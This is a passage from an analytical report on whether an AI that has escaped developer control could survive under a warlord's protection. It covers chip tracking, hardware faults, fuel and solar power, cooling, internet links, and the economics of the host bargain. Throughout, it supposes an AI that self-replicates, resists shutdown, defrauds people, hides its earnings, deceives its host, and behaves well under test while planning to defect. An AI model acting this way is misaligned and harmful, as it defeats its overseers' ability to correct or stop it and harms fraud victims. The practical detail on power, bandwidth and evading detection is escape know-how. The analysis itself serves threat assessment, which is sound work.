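Governments would find diverted chips more easily if they knew where every chip was. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and argues that states should track them reliably to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It recommends that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and use location features built into the chips. It also notes that verifying that obsolete chips have gone out of use is difficult. This matters for small hosts because an accelerator that a large company has retired may still be good enough to keep an AI running.

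No American law required location checks on chips at the start of December 2026, but Congress was close to passing one. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

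"Inventory monitoring" could be much weaker than tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, under which periodic visits by inspectors would be enough. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections should be random, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare.

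Under the strictest option, the chips would transmit their location. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

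Some location checks are already in use. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. By comparison, Epoch's figures imply a world stock equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties will be.

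The software runs on the customer's server and reports to a service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It therefore depends on the owner's cooperation, which the commander would not give. If a chip disappeared from a data centre in Malaysia, investigators could learn from such checks that it was gone, but not that it was in his compound. The checks might still reduce the supply reaching him by making diversion riskier for resellers.

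Chip tracking would probably work best against an attempt to gather thousands of accelerators, because that requires large shipments, which are hard to explain and leave many records. Eight missing chips could be mistaken for an ordinary inventory error.

### Faults, dust and heat

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best public figures on accelerator faults. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100 accelerators. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of these, and faults in their memory caused another 72. At that rate, there would be about nine such faults a year for every hundred accelerators.

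The table applies this rate and the H100 prices to the three scales.

| Installation | Accelerators | Manufacturer's price | Price on illegal resale | Accelerator faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | $0.2 million | $0.3–0.4 million | 0.7 |
| Thirty servers | 240 | $6 million | $9–12 million | 22 |
| A cluster like DeepSeek's | 2,048 | $51 million | $77–102 million | 186 |

If the commander ran a single server for a year, he would quite possibly see no accelerator faults. With 2,048 accelerators, he would have a fault every two days, so he would need a permanent repair crew and a regular supply of imported parts.

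These figures could be too high or too low for the compound. Some of Meta's faults would have needed only a restart, not a new chip, and training works the chips harder than light use does. But Meta had clean air, steady electricity and spare machines to take over. Power supplies caused only three of its interruptions, and they would very likely fail more often on a generator.

Heat slows chips slightly even in a good data centre. Meta found that its training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of midday warmth. Industry guidelines recommend that air enter a server at 18 to 27 °C, but summer afternoons in the Libyan interior often exceed 40 °C. Dust clogs filters and settles on the metal fins that cool the chips, and salty air on the coast corrodes contacts. Cooling equipment and filters can deal with all of this if someone cleans and replaces them.

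A technician can change a fan, a disk or a power supply in minutes if the right part is in the storeroom, but a failed accelerator is much harder to fix. In most eight-chip servers, the accelerators sit on a shared board that also carries the links between them, and a fault in those links can stop all eight. The manufacturer would normally send a replacement and an engineer, but the commander has no service contract, so he would need spare parts or a second server to strip for them.

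A hardware fault would not necessarily stop the AI. If four of the eight chips in a B200 server still work, they have about 720 GB of memory, which is enough for the 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model. Four H100s have 320 GB, which is too little for that model but plenty for one with 122 billion parameters. The AI would become less capable before it stopped running, if someone could get the remaining chips working and it had a smaller model to fall back on.

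Few people in a war zone have repaired an AI server, but many have related skills. Somali telephone companies built and ran mobile networks for years without an effective government, which took trained staff and imported equipment. An AI could guide a competent phone engineer through an unfamiliar repair, but if it has only one server, it can't give instructions while that server is off. A commander hosting the AI would then need a second computer with at least a small model on it, or a technician who already knew what to do.

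Armed groups have sometimes obtained technicians by force. Mexican journalists counted at least 36 engineers and technicians kidnapped between 2008 and 2012, and investigators suspected the Zetas, a drug cartel, of making some of them build its private radio network. The network covered a large part of the country and ran for several years. But Mexico has many engineers, and radio parts are easy to buy there, whereas a commander in a collapsed state might have to get both from abroad. A captive technician could also sabotage the server running the AI fairly easily.

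### Falling hardware needs

Everything so far assumes that the AI needs a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. That may not remain true for long, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of hardware.

In their copying experiment, Air and colleagues compared two models from the same Chinese family, each with 35 billion parameters and running on a single accelerator. The older model never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor did so in 4 of 31. The open-weight model that copied itself most reliably had only 27 billion parameters and ran on one accelerator, while the one with 122 billion needed two. Renting the hardware cost $1–2 an hour for the smaller model and $5–8 for the larger one. These tests involved few runs and one narrow task, so they show the direction of the trend better than its speed.

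The smaller models might not need data-centre hardware. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that puts the largest model the best consumer graphics card can run at about 40 billion parameters. By the memory rule, a model of that size takes up 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the card has 32 GB. The same analysis found that the best models such a card could run were a year or less behind the leading models on standard tests. The true lag may be greater, because small models often do worse in practice than their test scores suggest, particularly on long tasks.

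An AI that didn't need to run fast could manage with even less. Hobbyists have run very large models at a few words per second from ordinary computer memory, which is far cheaper than the memory on accelerators. This would be too slow to run hundreds of agents but might be enough for an AI that mainly needed to stay in existence.

The supply of older hardware is also growing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of these chips will eventually become surplus, and many left the factory before any tracking rule could apply to them. A gaming computer with one powerful card is much easier to replace than a server, and a local repair shop may be able to fix it.

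However, the banks and companies the AI would attack can use better models too. A model that fits on one card in 2028 might outperform the best of 2026 and still have trouble getting past defences that run on the best models of 2028. Falling hardware needs therefore make it easier for an AI to survive in the compound, but do much less to help it cause serious harm from there.

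## Electricity, cooling and internet connection

The commander's machine stops when the power fails, whether it is a data-centre server or a gaming computer. All the electricity it draws becomes heat that someone has to remove, and the AI needs an internet connection to defraud people abroad.

### The daily fuel bill

A server with eight H100 accelerators draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), and Nvidia (2023) tells data-centre planners to expect it to run at or near that level continuously during AI work. In a hot country, an air conditioner needs roughly another 3 kW to carry the heat outdoors. Wiring and battery chargers lose a little more, so 14 kW is a fair total. If a generator supplies all of it, the diesel it burns each day, *F*, in litres, is

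*F* = 24 × *P* / *e*

where *P* is the total power in kW and *e* is the number of kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity the generator gets from a litre. A diesel generator of the right size manages about 3.4 kWh. The server and its cooling then use 336 kWh a day and the generator burns about 100 litres, so a standard 200-litre drum lasts two days.

The newer B200 server needs more power, up to 14.3 kW before cooling according to Nvidia. With the same allowances, that comes to about 20 kW and 140 litres a day. Both figures are upper limits, because a server draws less when the AI is less active.

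The cost depends on who is buying the fuel. Black-market diesel in Libya reached 11 dinars (about $1.70) a litre in the summer of 2026, according to Arab News' *Libya power cuts push small businesses and weary citizens to brink*. The subsidised price was 0.15 dinars (about 2 cents). The table's figures are for H100 servers and diesel at the black-market price.

| Installation | Power with cooling | Diesel a day | Diesel cost a year |
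|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 14 kW | 100 litres | $62,000 |
| Thirty servers | 420 kW | 3,000 litres | $1.9 million |
| A cluster like DeepSeek's (256 servers) | 3,600 kW | 26,000 litres | $16 million |
| A thousand servers | 14,000 kW | 100,000 litres | $62 million |

Some businesses in Tripoli already burn more fuel than one server would need. Naseem Al-Akkari, who owns a restaurant chain there, told Reuters that he spends about 10,000 dinars a day on generators during the longest outages. At the peak price, that would buy about 900 litres of fuel, enough to run nine servers for a day. A militia that taxes a town could probably afford to run one server, and with subsidised fuel it would pay only about $850 a year.

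A thousand servers would need about three large tanker lorries of diesel a day, at a yearly cost of more than half of al-Shabaab's estimated income. A commander who wanted to run that many would have to protect a regular fuel convoy or take power from a power station, whose own fuel supply other people can interrupt. On 28 July 2026, protesters stormed the Mellitah gas complex west of Tripoli and shut it down. Several generating units ran out of fuel and stopped, and gas started flowing again only after the army retook the complex later that day (Sio and Ertima, 2026, *Libyan army secures Mellitah complex as gas supplies resume after protest shutdown*).

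Those thousand servers would draw 14 megawatts (MW, or thousands of kW), which is small by the standards of the leading developers. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites estimates of 295 MW for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and 751 MW for one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. An AI could therefore keep running without grid power at a price a militia can pay, but it could not grow much that way.

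### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power would free the commander from fuel deliveries. In the deserts of North Africa and Arabia, a kilowatt of panels yields roughly 5 kWh a day on average, after some allowance for dust and heat. One H100 server with cooling draws about 14 kW, so it would need about 70 kW of panels, covering about 330 square metres, somewhat more than a tennis court. It would also need about 220 kWh of batteries, as much as three or four electric cars hold, to run through sixteen hours of darkness and weak sun.

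At rough world prices, all this might cost between $100,000 and $200,000, which is less than the server's chips. It would pay for itself in two or three years if it replaced black-market diesel, but never if it replaced diesel at 2 cents a litre. The panels need regular cleaning, and a dust storm can cut their output for days. The commander would probably keep a generator for such days, because doubling the batteries would cost more.

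The AI could also run for only eight hours a day, around midday. It would then need very few batteries and about a third of the panels that it would need to run around the clock. An office with employees and customers could hardly keep those hours, but they would be workable for an AI whose main aim was to stay in existence, even if some emails had to wait until morning.

A thousand servers would need about a square kilometre of solar panels, including the gaps between them, and 220,000 kWh of batteries. Engineering firms routinely build solar farms of this size in peaceful countries, but a commander in a war zone would have to bring in the firm and its equipment, then guard the whole site for years.

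If models keep getting more efficient, the smallest installation would be a gaming computer with one strong graphics card, which draws about 0.7 kW including some cooling. Powering it would take 5 litres of diesel a day or about eight solar panels, which a prosperous household could afford.

### Heat, outages and unsteady voltage

Cooling is at least as urgent as power, because a server quickly heats a closed room. Nvidia specifies an airflow of about 4.4 cubic metres a minute per kilowatt, or 45 cubic metres a minute for one H100 server, which is roughly all the air in a small bedroom. If the air conditioner failed and the doors stayed shut, the air in that bedroom would warm by about 11 °C a minute. Walls and furniture would absorb some of the heat, but the server would still slow its chips and then switch itself off within minutes rather than hours. The commander therefore has to put the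 cooling on the same backup supply as the server.

Nvidia rates the H100 server for incoming air of up to 30 °C near sea level, and the B200 server for up to 35 °C. The H100 limit falls to 25 °C above about 300 metres and 20 °C above about 1,500 metres, because thinner air carries away less heat. Sanaa, the capital of Yemen, has a mild climate but is at about 2,250 metres, so a room there at a comfortable 24 °C would be too warm for the H100 server.

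In dry places, the commander could replace the air conditioner with an evaporative cooler, which blows air through wet pads and uses much less electricity. But to cool one H100 server, it would have to evaporate about 360 litres of water a day, more than three times the volume of the diesel. The water supply may also fail when the power does. During this summer's blackouts in Libya, the pipelines that carry groundwater from the Sahara to the cities stopped too, according to Arab News.

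Help Net Security reports that racks drawing more than 100 kW, which hold the newest accelerators packed close together, must have liquid cooling. This requires pumps, pipes and coolant, and a leak can ruin the equipment. The commander could avoid liquid cooling by choosing older servers and spacing them out. Nvidia's planning guide includes a layout with only one H100 server in each rack.

Outages interrupt an AI more than they damage it. The weights stay on the disk when the power fails, but everything in the accelerators' memory is lost, including the text each agent was working on. How much work the agents lose depends on how often they saved it. Once the power returns, the server can load a terabyte of weights from its own disks in a few minutes. The power went out more than ten times during Al-Akkari's interview with Reuters, so an unprotected server would have spent most of that conversation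 restarting.

The usual remedy is a battery unit that carries the load for a few minutes while a generator starts. It also smooths the voltage, because these servers accept only 200 to 240 volts. Their power supplies cut out when the voltage sags, and a surge when the grid comes back can burn them out. Each server has several spare power supplies. The H100 server still runs at full speed after losing two but stops after losing a third. The B200 server slows down after losing two and stops after losing four. The spares protect a server from a worn-out part or a loose cable, but a surge from a shared generator can hit every power supply at once.

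A generator that runs day and night has to stop for an oil change about every 250 hours, or roughly every ten days. The commander would need two generators and someone to service them on schedule, even when there is fighting nearby.

### Bitcoin mining in Libya

Businesses have already tried something similar to hosting an AI in a divided country, by mining Bitcoin in Libya. Miners run computers day and night that compete to solve a numerical puzzle for new coins, and electricity is their main running cost. Libyan electricity costs as little as $0.004 per kWh, a fortieth of the American average, and many customers don't pay even that, according to Yousef in *Blame It on the Bitcoin*. Miners came despite the central bank's 2018 ban on dealing in cryptocurrencies.

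Nobody has a reliable count of Libya's Bitcoin mines. The most quoted estimate is that Libya did 0.6% of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2021, more than any other Arab or African country and any European country except Norway. According to The New Arab's *Low-cost Libya becomes regional centre for energy intensive bitcoin mining operations*, this figure was an average over eight months and put Libya ninth in the world. China led the same ranking with 71.7%, so the data almost certainly predate China's ban on mining in June 2021.

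The other common estimate is that mining took about 2% of Libya's electricity. The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025) gives this as 0.855 terawatt-hours a year, or a continuous 98 MW, though the figure does not appear to come from a meter. Yousef puts mining worldwide at 97 terawatt-hours a year, and 0.6% of that would be a continuous 66 MW. Either amount would power several thousand AI servers and their cooling. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that unlicensed operators in a country with two rival governments obtained far more electricity than one AI would need.

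Libyan officials have given much larger figures. The prime minister, Abdul Hamid Dbeibah, has said that each illegal mining operation wastes 1,000 to 1,500 MW. One such site would use at least ten times as much power as the estimates above give for the whole industry. It also could not have gone unnoticed on the grid, where the sudden loss of about 1,350 MW on 17 July 2026 blacked out most of the country (Ertima, 2026, *الدبيبة يتهم شركة الكهرباء بـ"الفشل" عقب انقطاع واسع للتيار بليبيا*). Dbeibah had a reason to exaggerate because the public was blaming his government for the outages. Yousef points out that generating capacity had been falling since 2013 and could meet only two-thirds of peak summer demand even without the miners.

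Libyan Express' *Libya's crypto boom goes underground* gives the fullest account of who protected the mines. It says that militias loyal to Saddam Haftar, a son of the commander who controls eastern Libya, provided secure sites, electricity, internet access and logistical support in return for a share of the profits. A commander hosting an AI would have almost exactly the same arrangement with it. But this account is also the least reliable, because the article is an opinion piece, relies on unnamed sources and repeats the implausible figure of 1,000 to 1,500 MW per site. Yousef separately reports that analysts had traced some mining to buildings that housed government offices, so militias may not have been the only hosts.

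The raids are better documented. Libya Security Monitor's *Chinese citizens arrested following raids on bitcoin mining farms in western region* (2023) reports that in six days in June 2023, security forces shut down seven mining farms run by Chinese groups in and around Misrata, Zliten and Tripoli, and arrested about 70 Chinese citizens. In Zliten, police detained 50 people and prosecutors released a video of windowless buildings with dozens of industrial fans, according to The New Arab's *Libya says arrests 50 Chinese in crackdown on crypto mining*. The authorities reportedly seized 100,000 devices in that raid, which is hard to believe because even at 1 kW each, they would have drawn as much power as the higher estimate for all mining in Libya.

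In April 2024 the authorities in Benghazi, in eastern Libya, confiscated more than 1,000 machines, so not all miners were safe in the part of the country where militias are said to have protected them. In November 2025 the appeal court in Tripoli sentenced nine people to three years in prison for mining inside an iron factory in Zliten, the same town as in 2023. The court also confiscated their machines and ordered them to give up their earnings, according to Libya Update's *3-year prison sentence for 9 defendants who used the Zliten factory* (2025).

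The law was still unclear at the end of 2025. Nadia Mohammed, a lawyer in Tripoli, told The New Arab that Libya has never explicitly criminalised mining, and that courts usually convict miners of related offences, such as stealing electricity or importing banned equipment. She also said new mines were opening faster than the authorities could close them. The grid has since become much worse for miners. Sio and Ertima reported that, after two years of improvement, rationing exceeded 14 hours a day in some areas in July 2026. The analysts Arab News interviewed about the crisis blamed the heat, a shortage of gas, fuel smuggling and corruption, and did not mention mining.

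The Libyan case partly supports the idea that a commander could host an AI. Operators kept power-hungry computers running in a contested country and found skilled foreigners willing to live there and maintain them. But the mining farms were safe only while the local armed forces tolerated them. When those forces changed their minds, they closed seven farms in less than a week, and no foreign government had to intervene.

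### How mining differs from running an AI

An AI could not use the miners' machines, because a Bitcoin miner's chips can perform only one calculation and cannot run a language model. The machines are also much simpler than AI servers and work independently, so if ten out of a thousand fail, the farm loses 1% of its income. In an AI server, one fault can stop all eight accelerators.

Mining also copes better with power cuts. After an outage, a miner starts on the current puzzle and has lost only the income from the hours when it was off. An AI in the middle of a fraud may lose track of a conversation, miss a deadline or arouse suspicion by falling silent for a day and a half. Both need very little data, but a miner needs a steady connection because an answer that arrives late earns nothing, whereas an AI can prepare its messages offline and send them later.

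An AI can afford much more expensive electricity than a cryptocurrency miner can. The machines seized in Benghazi reportedly earned $45,000 a month, or about $45 each. If each drew 3 kW, a typical figure, it would have used about 2,200 kWh a month. That much electricity costs $9 at the Libyan tariff and about $1,100 if generated with black-market diesel, so a mine without subsidised power would quickly go bankrupt. One AI server needs about $5,000 of black-market diesel a month, which an AI that stole $10,000 a month could pay for twice over. A national grid collapse that ruined the miners might therefore only raise the AI's costs.

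### How much data an AI moves

AI agents need little internet traffic, because the model runs inside the compound and its reasoning does not have to cross the internet link. If 44 agents, the number that fit on a B200 server, each sent 50 words a second, far faster than anyone types, they would together need about a tenth of a megabit per second (Mbit/s) at six bytes a word. Reading takes more, because a typical web page contains 2 or 3 megabytes of pictures and code. If every agent opened one page a minute, they would together need about 15 Mbit/s, which an ordinary home connection can carry.

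Moving the model itself is much slower. The time in seconds, *t*, is

*t* = 8 × *S* / *R*

where *S* is the size of the file in megabytes and *R* is the speed of the link in Mbit/s. One terabyte is a million megabytes, so at 100 Mbit/s the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiment would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes. At 10 Mbit/s the terabyte takes more than nine days.

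Consumer satellite services usually upload data much more slowly than they download it, with upload speeds often between 10 and 20 Mbit/s. The commander could therefore download a new open-weight model in a day, while the AI would need most of a week to upload a copy of itself. An operator would also notice a week of continuous uploading much more easily than a few emails. An AI that hoped to start new copies abroad could get them there faster by persuading someone to carry a drive across the border.

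### Who can cut the connection

The compound could reach the internet by cable, by microwave or by satellite, and outsiders have a different hold on each.

Fibre-optic cables carry most of the world's internet traffic. They cross the sea floor and come ashore at a small number of landing stations, where local telephone companies connect to them. Those companies depend on larger foreign carriers, which can refuse to pass their traffic on, as they did with al-Barakaat in 2001. Accidents can also cut the connection. In June 2017 a container ship damaged the cable serving Mogadishu, and much of southern Somalia had little or no internet for about three weeks.

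Foreign carriers can block a single network address without cutting off a country. But telephone companies in poorer countries often put thousands of customers behind one address, so the block would affect all of them. Only the local company could distinguish the compound from its other customers, and the commander's men could attack the company's staff and towers.

Microwave links carry data by radio from tower to tower, usually 30 to 50 kilometres apart, and each tower must be in sight of the next. A town 300 kilometres from the coast would need at least five towers in between, each with its own power supply. Foreign companies can cut such a chain only where it joins a cable or crosses a border. Inside the territory, anyone who holds one of the tower sites, including the commander's rivals, can also cut it.

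A satellite terminal needs no local network and draws about 100 watts, less than 1% of what the server and its cooling need. Geostationary satellites orbit at 36,000 kilometres, so a question and its answer take at least half a second in total. This delay is irritating on the telephone but makes no difference to email. Low-orbit satellites, such as Starlink's, fly at about 550 kilometres, so the delay is much shorter. The operator of either system can disable individual terminals, as SpaceX did in Myanmar, if it knows which ones to switch off. This makes satellite the easiest of the three links to cut without affecting anyone else.

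A commander with all three links would be harder to cut off. A foreign carrier, a company in a neighbouring country and perhaps two or three satellite operators would all have to end service, and they answer to different governments. If one of these governments wanted the AI to keep running, the link under its authority might stay open.

A partial internet cut would achieve little. One hour a day at 10 Mbit/s is enough to transfer 4.5 gigabytes, or several thousand books of plain text, so an AI could still send and receive all its emails. But it could no longer break into networks as fast as in July's attack on Hugging Face, where the agents had to respond to what they found within seconds or minutes.

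### What an AI could do while disconnected

Without an internet connection, the AI would keep most of its abilities but could reach very few people. It could still translate captured documents, plan the commander's supplies, keep his tax records, write his propaganda, and write malicious software for someone else to deliver. All of this is useful to a militia, but an ordinary open-weight model that nobody is looking for could do most of it.

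The AI could also communicate by courier. After Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, American officials said that he had kept in touch with his organisation this way for years from a house in Pakistan with no telephone or internet. He typed his messages on a computer, and a courier took them on a flash drive to a distant internet café and brought back the replies. An AI could use this method for slow work such as directing human accomplices, but it would work less well for fraud, because few victims would wait several days for each answer. The courier might also be followed, which is how the Americans found bin Laden.

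Without an internet connection, the AI would lose most of its independence. It could not earn money without the commander's help or send out a copy of itself, and its knowledge of the world would gradually go out of date. It would also depend on him for nearly everything it learned. If he told it that the fuel was running out or that a rival was about to attack, it would have few ways to check.

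## What a warlord or militia gains, and why the deal is hard to keep

The commander decides every month whether to keep the AI. He will keep it only while it is worth more to him running than sold, stripped for parts or handed to a foreign government.

### What the AI could offer

The AI could commit fraud, break into companies or do paid remote work under false names, and give the warlord part of the proceeds. In November 2026 police in Yangon, Myanmar, arrested 105 people on suspicion of running online scams from a house. Staff there reportedly earned about $750 a month (DVB, *Myanmar authorities scrutinize foreigners in Yangon*, 2026). Forty-four workers at that wage would cost $33,000 a month, while a B200 server running 44 agents would burn about $7,000 of diesel a month at Libya's black-market price. An AI could therefore undercut human scammers if its agents were about as good at the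 work.

The AI could also take over translation, record-keeping and propaganda, and leaders are more likely to want this help in a long war. But a free open-weight model could do most of this too.

An uncontrolled AI has to offer a warlord something an ordinary model can't. It might break into well-defended banks, deceive a foreign intelligence service for months, or predict a rival's moves well enough to win battles. Only a very capable system could do any of these. Even then, better plans wouldn't add men or vehicles to a militia with forty men and six pickup trucks. Kempkey and colleagues judged that AI help with planning would probably make terrorist attacks more frequent and more successful, but that the attacks would still be physically difficult to carry out. They were least confident that AI could help separate armed groups work together, because they found no precedent for it.

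The commander can count the money the AI brings in, but he can't judge its military advice until he has followed it. So the services that would set this AI apart from a free model are the ones he would find hardest to value in advance.

### A bargain that no court enforces

If a hosting company in Frankfurt keeps a customer's money and switches off the server, the customer can sue. Neither the AI nor the commander can sue the other, so each will keep a promise only while doing so is to their advantage.

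Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why an armed man might take only part of what other people produce. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit, who controls one area and keeps other thieves out, does better by taking a regular share and protecting the rest, since he can tax the same people again next year. Olson drew the idea from the case of Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord who taxed his subjects heavily in the 1920s but suppressed roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits.

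Olson added that a stationary bandit who expects to lose power soon will behave like a roving one. If he has only a few months left in power, he gains more by seizing a herder's cattle than by taxing their milk.

Some evidence for the theory comes from eastern Congo. *On the Origins of the State* (Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) found that when the price of coltan, a bulky ore, rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled at the mines and taxed the output. When the price of gold rose, they tended to tax households in the miners' home villages, because gold is easy to hide. An AI's earnings would be even easier to hide than gold, so the commander would probably charge a fixed rent instead of trusting the AI to report its income.

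Even without confiscating anything, a host can exploit a tenant by raising the rent once the tenant has made an investment it cannot move. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose the AI buys thirty servers, which could cost $9–12 million on the illegal market, and they earn $1 million a month after fuel. The commander agreed to a monthly rent of $300,000, but once the servers are in his building he can demand $900,000, and the AI will do better by paying than by losing them. An AI that expected this would install fewer servers, or none. But the higher rent would also give the commander more income to lose if he sold the servers.

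### When the host keeps the deal

Suppose the AI pays the commander *p* dollars a month, starting now. He values later payments less, partly because he is impatient and partly because he may be dead or driven out before they arrive. Let *δ* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that he puts on a dollar due next month compared with a dollar today. If he expects the arrangement to continue indefinitely, it is worth

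*p* + *pδ* + *pδ*² + … = *p*/(1 − *δ*)

Let *V* be what he gets by seizing or selling the system. If this ends the payments, he keeps the deal only while

*p*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *V*

At a rent of $1 million a month, a fairly secure commander with a *δ* of 0.98 values the deal at $50 million. A commander who sees a one in five chance of losing his town each month might have a *δ* of 0.80, and would value the same deal at only $5 million. The gap is this large because the discount compounds every month. A dollar due in a year is worth 78 cents to the first commander and 7 cents to the second.

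A single server does badly on this test. If its AI steals $10,000 a month and uses $5,000 of black-market diesel, the commander gets at most $5,000. Even at a *δ* of 0.98, that income is worth at most $250,000 to him, while the chips might sell illegally for $300,000 or more. He would get less for used chips in a war zone, where buyers are few, but he would still be strongly tempted to sell.

He could also keep the machines and run an ordinary model on them. Suppose this would earn him *q* a month. By betraying the AI he then gives up only the difference, so he keeps the deal while

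(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *R*

where *R* is whatever someone pays him for the betrayal. With a *p* of $1 million, a *q* of $600,000 and a *δ* of 0.98, the AI's extra value to him is $20 million, not $50 million. As free models improve, *q* rises and the bargain gets weaker, unless the uncontrolled AI improves as fast.

A known end date would make the deal even harder to keep. If the commander learned that the AI planned to leave in June, he would have no later payments to protect and would seize the machines in June. The AI would expect this and have little reason to pay him in May, which would give him a reason to seize them in May, and so on back to the present. The deal is more stable if neither side knows when it will end.

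### Rivals, heirs and rewards

A strong rival lowers *δ* because the commander is less sure he will still hold the town next year. The rival might also capture the machines. He could then keep the AI as a tenant, but he owes it nothing and may not know what it is.

The commander's death raises the same difficulty. His promises were personal, and his heirs may fight over the compound. Each would then need cash immediately and have little reason to plan far ahead. Armed groups often try to avoid this by keeping command in the family, but a son who takes over may be less patient than his father.

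Foreign governments can raise *R* directly by offering a reward. In July 2003 American troops killed Saddam Hussein's sons Uday and Qusay in a villa in Mosul, and the United States paid $30 million to the informant who had revealed their location. Press reports widely identified him as the villa's owner, who had been sheltering them. To match $30 million, an AI would have to pay the commander $600,000 a month at a *δ* of 0.98, and $6 million a month at 0.80, even if he had no other use for the machines. He might doubt that the foreigners would pay, or fear arrest when he came to collect, but they could reduce that doubt by paying a few informants promptly and in public.

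The deal also has to be worth keeping for everyone who can betray it. In Karen News' *Buildings suspected of telecom scam use under construction in Hlaingbwe* (2026), a woman living near a suspected scam compound in Myanmar said in April 2026 that her uncle worked there as a night watchman for 300,000 kyat (under $150) a month and a bag of rice. At a *δ* of 0.98, a job paying $150 a month is worth $7,500. A foreign government could easily offer a guard a hundred times that for a photograph and a location. Wages that low would not keep the guards quiet, so the commander would have to rely on fear or kinship.

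### What the AI can threaten, and what it can hide

The commander's main threat is to switch the AI off. If the copy in his compound is the only one, the AI might give up nearly all its earnings to stay running. If other copies exist, it would lose only the machines and its work in progress, so he can't demand as much. The threat is also less likely to deter it from cheating him.

The warlord could also sell a copy of the AI's weights to a foreign intelligence service and keep collecting his monthly payments, at least until the AI finds out.

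The balance of power could also shift as the commander came to rely on the AI for daily work. If it read his officers' messages and controlled the accounts that held his money, switching it off might do him too much harm. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left so much of their government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, that one mayor, Pepin the Short, was able to depose the last king in 751. Pepin had an army, while the AI would have only the commander's. But the AI could tell the commander that a deputy was planning a coup, and he might have no independent way to check. He could protect himself by keeping a paper ledger, a second adviser and control of the power switch, but these precautions would make the AI less useful to him.

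The commander also cannot verify what the AI intends. With a new human ally, he can ask about the person's family, reputation and history. He could test the AI by feeding it false news and watching what it did, but the *International AI Safety Report* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An AI that planned to abandon him in a year would behave until then much like one that planned to stay.

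### Scam compounds on Myanmar's border

The closest precedent for this bargain is in eastern Myanmar. Since the army seized power in February 2021, criminal syndicates, most of them Chinese, have built many walled compounds along the Thai border. Workers there, many of them trafficked and held by force, defraud people abroad with fake romances and investments. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute counted 11 dedicated compounds on this border at the time of the coup (The Strategist, *Cyberfraud epicentre*, 2025). In *Scamland Myanmar*, Ruser (2025) located 27 in Myawaddy township alone and calculated from satellite images that compounds on the border had expanded by an average of 13.5 acres a month.

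The main host is the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia that renamed itself the Karen National Army (KNA) in 2024. The United States put sanctions on it and its leader, Saw Chit Thu, in May 2025. According to the US Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*, the militia leases land to the syndicates, sells them utilities and guards their compounds. A KNA spokesman denied any part in the scams and said "we just lease the land", IntelliNews' *US sanctions Karen National Army leader, two sons over cyber scams* reported.

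The militia is also a part-owner in at least one place. Justice For Myanmar's *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025) reports that it holds 20% of the company behind Yatai New City, the huge development at its headquarters town of Shwe Kokko. This stake eases the hold-up problem, because a landlord who ruins the business loses part of his investment. Thailand arrested the militia's Chinese partner in the company, She Zhijiang, in 2022. Two years later Saw Chit Thu showed his loyalty by holding a prayer ceremony for him, though this required little sacrifice.

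According to Justice For Myanmar, the United States Institute of Peace estimated the annual profit from Shwe Kokko at $192 million, half for the militia and half for Myanmar's army. The militia's half comes to $8 million a month. At a *δ* of 0.98, that continuing income is worth $400 million, and at 0.80 it is worth $40 million. These values rest on an estimate, but they may help explain why the militia was hard to buy off.

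The army's share matters because the militia is not fully independent. Ruser argues that the army protects the industry to keep the loyalty of allied militias, whose help it needs in the civil war. The army has let such militias fund themselves through crime since the 1960s, starting with the opium trade. In 2020 an elected government investigated Yatai New City and halted construction. Weeks before the coup, the militia reportedly agreed to lead military operations in the area if the army let it carry on its business. Construction then resumed.

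Even the militia's enemies have tolerated the compounds at times. Ruser quotes a local source who told The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news outlet, that however fierce the fighting nearby, "not a single bullet lands here". People linked to leaders of the Karen National Union (KNU), a rebel group fighting the army, leased out the land for the KK Park compound, while the Border Guard Force guarded it. The KNU has since removed the officials responsible and now opposes the scams.

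### Cutting the power and the satellite links

Thailand sold the border towns much of their electricity. In 2023 it cut the supply to Shwe Kokko and the area around KK Park. The compounds switched to generators, and more than a hundred new structures went up at Yatai New City between December 2022 and December 2024, according to Justice For Myanmar.

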